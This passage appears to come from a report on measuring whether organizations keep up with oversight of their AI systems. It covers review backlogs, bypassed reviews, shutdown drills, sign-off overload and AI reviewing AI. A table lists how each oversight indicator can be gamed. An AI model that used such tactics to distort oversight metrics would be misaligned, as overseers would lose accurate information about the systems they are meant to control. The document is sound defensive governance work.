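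The shortage may not delay launches. A team under pressure will probably review new systems first, because project managers are waiting for those reviews and nobody is waiting for a re-review. By the 36th month, the team would have 200 hours left for 300 hours of re-reviews, so it would miss a third of them. Every new system would still get a prompt review, and only a count of overdue re-reviews would reveal the problem.

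### Eight indicators

An organization could watch for these problems with eight measurements, most of which rely on records that it should already keep.

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Warning pattern | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of systems inventoried | Listed systems among those a separate search finds ÷ all systems the search finds | Inventory, purchase records, network logs | Searches keep finding unlisted systems | Search only the best-run departments |
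| Coverage weighted by materiality | Total weight of reviewed systems ÷ total weight of systems in use | Inventory, materiality ratings, dated reviews | A fall, or a rise that comes from lower ratings | Rate unreviewed systems as minor |
| Review waiting time | Decision date − request date, including the wait so far for open requests | Request log | A rise, especially for important systems | Tell teams to file their requests later |
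| Overdue re-reviews | Systems past their re-review date ÷ systems in use | Review calendar | Growth for several months in a row | Lengthen the interval, or do shallow re-reviews |
| Load per reviewer | Systems in use, or amount of AI output ÷ qualified reviewers | Inventory, usage logs, staff records | A rise without better tools or methods | Count untrained staff as qualified |
| Bypassed reviews | Launches without a required review ÷ launches that required one | Launch logs and approvals | A rising share, or any important system | Approve systems after launch, or invent exemptions |
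| Decisions changed | Reviews that stopped, delayed or altered a system ÷ reviews completed | Review records | A fall while load per reviewer rises | Ask for trivial changes |
| Tested shutdown time | Time from the start of an unannounced drill until the system stops | Drill records | Slower stops, or no recent drill | Test easy systems, or warn the staff |

The first indicator requires a search that is independent of the inventory. Suppose a company lists 60 AI systems, and a search of purchase records and network logs finds 40, of which 30 are on the list. The list then covers about 75% of the company's AI systems, so the true total is about 80. The real share is probably lower, since tools that staff have kept off the list may also be hard to find in the logs.

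Weighting review coverage by materiality prevents many minor systems from obscuring a few important ones. Suppose a bank has seven important systems and 93 minor ones, and has reviewed two of the important systems and 80 of the minor ones. Its unweighted coverage is 82%. If each important system counts as ten minor ones, coverage is 61% (100/163). The bank could raise that to 79% without any further reviews by relabelling four of the unreviewed important systems as minor. Someone outside the project teams should therefore approve any reduction in a system's materiality rating.

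Waiting time is misleading if it covers only finished cases. A team that decides ten easy cases in three days each and leaves five hard ones untouched for six months would report an average of three days.

Bypassing an AI review is like disabling a safety device in a plant. Hopkins found that companies use the disabling of safety devices as an indicator of process safety. In its September survey, EY asked only whether companies had ever bypassed their AI governance. Tracking the share of launches that skip review would show whether the practice is becoming more common.

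The share of reviews that change a decision is the hardest indicator to interpret. A drop may mean that tired reviewers are approving everything, or that project teams have learned to submit better systems. To find out which, a manager could add cases with known faults to the queue without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers still catch the planted faults, the systems have probably improved.

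Offshore drilling offers a model for testing shutdown time. Drillers have to notice a "kick", an unwanted flow into the well that can lead to a blowout, and act at once. According to Hopkins, BP and the rig operator Transocean tested crews without warning, perhaps once a week, by simulating a kick and timing the response. On the night of the 2010 Macondo blowout, the Deepwater Horizon crew still took about 40 minutes to recognize the kick, and by then it was too late. A little over a month earlier, a real kick on the same rig had gone unnoticed for 33 minutes. That earlier delay was a warning, and the drills evidently did not ensure a fast response to a real kick.

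An AI shutdown drill should measure the time from when the fault appears, not from when someone decides to switch the system off. A chatbot that an engineer can stop in two minutes may still mislead customers for a week if nobody notices. Only 12% of respondents to ISACA's 2026 poll said their organization had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI.

Most of these indicators measure safety work rather than safety, so they are easy to distort without lying. Hopkins points out that a manager who has to train more people can shorten the course without guilt, whereas understating the number of equipment failures requires some dishonesty. A review team can likewise clear its overdue re-reviews by spending two hours on each instead of ten. Managers should therefore read any count of completed work alongside a measure of quality, such as the share of planted faults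 that reviewers catch. They should also find out why a number is poor before penalizing anyone, since the team may lack staff.

### Why human sign-off can hide overload

An overloaded team that reviews systems before launch builds up a visible backlog, but a person who approves each AI output as it appears may not, because they can keep up by spending less time on each one.

Suppose a clerk has eight hours a day to check AI-drafted letters. If the number of letters rises from 40 to 240 a day, the time for each falls from 12 minutes to two. The clerk still signs every letter, so coverage stays at 100% and no backlog forms. But if 5% of letters contain a serious error, and a careful reading catches 80% of errors while a skim catches 20%, undetected errors rise from one every two or three days to nearly ten a day. Of the eight indicators, load per reviewer would show this most directly, and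 the share of letters that the clerk changes would also fall.

Frequent warnings can also dull people's attention. One worker on the Deepwater Horizon, quoted by Hopkins, said that gas alerts were so common that "I had actually become somewhat immune to them". The worker started paying attention only when the gas reached the level at which welding and grinding had to stop. That may have been sensible, since most alerts were for gas that drilling routinely releases, but it meant that people might ignore an alert.

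Software companies report a similar effect on code review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers told Anthropic that their developers were stretched thin and skimmed many proposed changes. Before Anthropic introduced an automated reviewer, only 16% of its own proposed changes received substantive comments. This field evidence comes from a company selling a remedy, and it doesn't show how many faults people missed, because many changes may have needed no comment. A controlled test would give reviewers the same faulty cases at different workloads and compare how many faults they caught.

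Financial regulators began to question human sign-off in 2026. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, considered retaining overall accountability more important than human sign-off. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in a speech that relying on a person to check every action an AI agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026) of Reuters saw the speech as a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough, but now signalled a need for AI-specific rules.

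Firms had raised the same doubts with the Bank of England at three meetings in late 2025. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said their usual way of validating models would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring results and on setting limits for whole systems. Banks and insurers have an interest in lighter validation, so their view alone would not be strong evidence, but Breeden, who has no such interest, reached a similar conclusion about agents.

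If an agent takes 50,000 actions a day, checking each for 30 seconds would take 417 hours, or 52 people working eight hours each. One person could instead check a random sample of 200 actions for two minutes each. If 1% of actions were faulty, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one faulty action. If 0.1% were faulty, the chance would be only 18%, although the agent would still be making 50 mistakes a day. Sampling can therefore replace sign-off on every action for common faults, but to guard against rare and serious ones, an organization needs firm limits on what the agent can do.

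### When output grows faster than people

Anthropic is an example of how quickly the load on each engineer can grow. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a step towards selling shares to the public, on 26 October. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reports two figures from an amended version. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

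Engineers' output in the second quarter, measured in lines of code per engineer, was eight times the 2024 level, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If this figure measures the same thing as the earlier one, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. The two may not be comparable, because the earlier figure describes the typical engineer and the later one could be an average, which a few engineers running many agents could pull up. Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

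The quantity of code matters for oversight, though, because someone or something has to check it. Suppose that in 2024 each engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code, and that this covered all of it. Reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take each engineer 45 hours a day. Engineers who did nothing but read code for eight hours a day would cover 18% of it.

The published figures do not show how much of the code people read, whether they focus on the riskiest parts, or how many faults reach users. Some of the code may also need little checking. Anthropic notes that staff use Claude to build exploratory tools they would otherwise never have made, and a fault in one of those may not matter much. The 45-fold increase therefore shows that the method of review must have changed, but it does not show that the code is less safe.

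In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. If Claude spread the fixes over the month, it made about 36 each working day, too many for one person to review closely. The engineer could instead count the errors before and after, which would give good evidence that the fixes worked but would not reveal new faults they introduced elsewhere.

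### Letting AI do the reviewing

Organizations can use AI to review AI output, since an automated reviewer does not get tired and its capacity can grow with the amount it has to check. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they take effect. Anthropic reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the reviewer. More comments do not necessarily mean more faults found, but an increase of that size suggests that earlier reviews had missed things worth raising.

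Anthropic also tested the tool on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. The company's engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third would be a real gain, but most would still have got through. The company was also assessing its own product on cases it already knew about, and it gave no figure for false alarms.

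A gain of a third is also small compared with the growth in output. If an engineer produces 45 times as much code with the same number of faults per line, and automated review removes a third of the faults that would otherwise reach users, 30 times as many faults as before will still reach users. To keep that number constant, better code and better checks would together have to cut the faults per line that reach users by 98%. The comparison is rough, since many lines are harmless and Anthropic expects Claude's code to become better than its engineers' own.

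A second check adds less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose human reviewers miss 20 faults in every 100. An automated reviewer that catches two-thirds of all faults might be expected to miss about seven of those 20. But if the faults that people miss are also harder for the AI, and it catches only a third of them, about 13 remain. The overlap could be greater when the same model writes and reviews the work. A model that misreads written descriptions of drug doses, as Duke's did, might repeat the mistake when checking its own summary.

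Automated review can also make the indicators look better than they should. As soon as a company switches it on, coverage jumps to 100% and waiting times fall to almost nothing, whether or not the tool finds anything. Companies should therefore report human and automated reviews separately and test both with planted faults. The automated reviewer is itself an AI system in use, so companies should also include it in the inventory and re-review it, particularly when the supplier updates the model.

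Despite these limits, automated review is probably necessary wherever AI output has grown many times faster than staff, because otherwise people would often skim the output or not review it at all. It works best as a first filter that leaves people more time for important systems and unusual cases. A company that uses it to justify cutting reviewers may lose the only people who could tell when the filter has stopped working.

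### Setting thresholds

A warning is useful only if someone has decided in advance what to do about it. HSE tells plants to set a tolerance for each leading indicator, follow up any deviation and review the tolerances later. APRA now expects the boards of Australian banks, insurers and pension funds to do something similar for AI, including setting "clearly defined triggers" for timely action when AI does not operate as expected. Neither regulator gives numerical thresholds for AI, but an organization can work out some of its own.

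The workload threshold depends on how long it takes to add capacity. In the re-review example, the work grows by about eight hours a month. If the company needs six months to hire and train a reviewer, it should start hiring when the workload reaches 350 hours a month, which is 50 hours below the limit. That happens in the 18th month, when the team still has an eighth of its time free and nobody is complaining about delays.

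The threshold for shutdown time depends on how much harm the organization will accept. If a bank's faulty chatbot would mislead 200 customers an hour and the bank wants to limit the total to 100, staff must be able to notice the fault and stop the chatbot within 30 minutes.

The threshold for planted faults has to allow for chance. A team that normally catches 80% of them will catch 12 or fewer out of 20 by chance only about 3% of the time. A result that low should lead to an investigation, but a drop from 16 to 14 should not. A single bypassed review of an important system is enough reason to ask who approved the launch and why.

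The threshold should also trigger a decision the organization would rather avoid, such as pausing minor launches until the team has caught up. Awareness of a problem may not be enough, since BP knew that leaks were increasing at Texas City. Hopkins supports making senior managers answerable for such numbers, partly through their pay, but would match each target to what the manager controls. A personnel manager can't prevent gas leaks but can make sure that safety-critical posts are filled, and in an AI organization could answer for vacancies among reviewers. Rewarding the review team for completing more reviews would be riskier, since the team could meet the target by doing them badly.

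No published study appears to show that any of the eight indicators predicts harm from AI. The Texas City figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because leaks may also have risen at refineries that had no explosion. The main argument for the indicators is that checks find faults, but how much harm that prevents is still unknown.

Several hospitals or banks could jointly test indicators such as overdue re-reviews and load per reviewer. They would record the indicators every month while outside reviewers, without seeing the figures, rechecked a random sample of AI outputs. If undetected errors rose in the months after an indicator did, that indicator would have some predictive value. Undetected errors are far more common than serious injuries or losses, so this study could give an answer sooner than one that measured serious harm.
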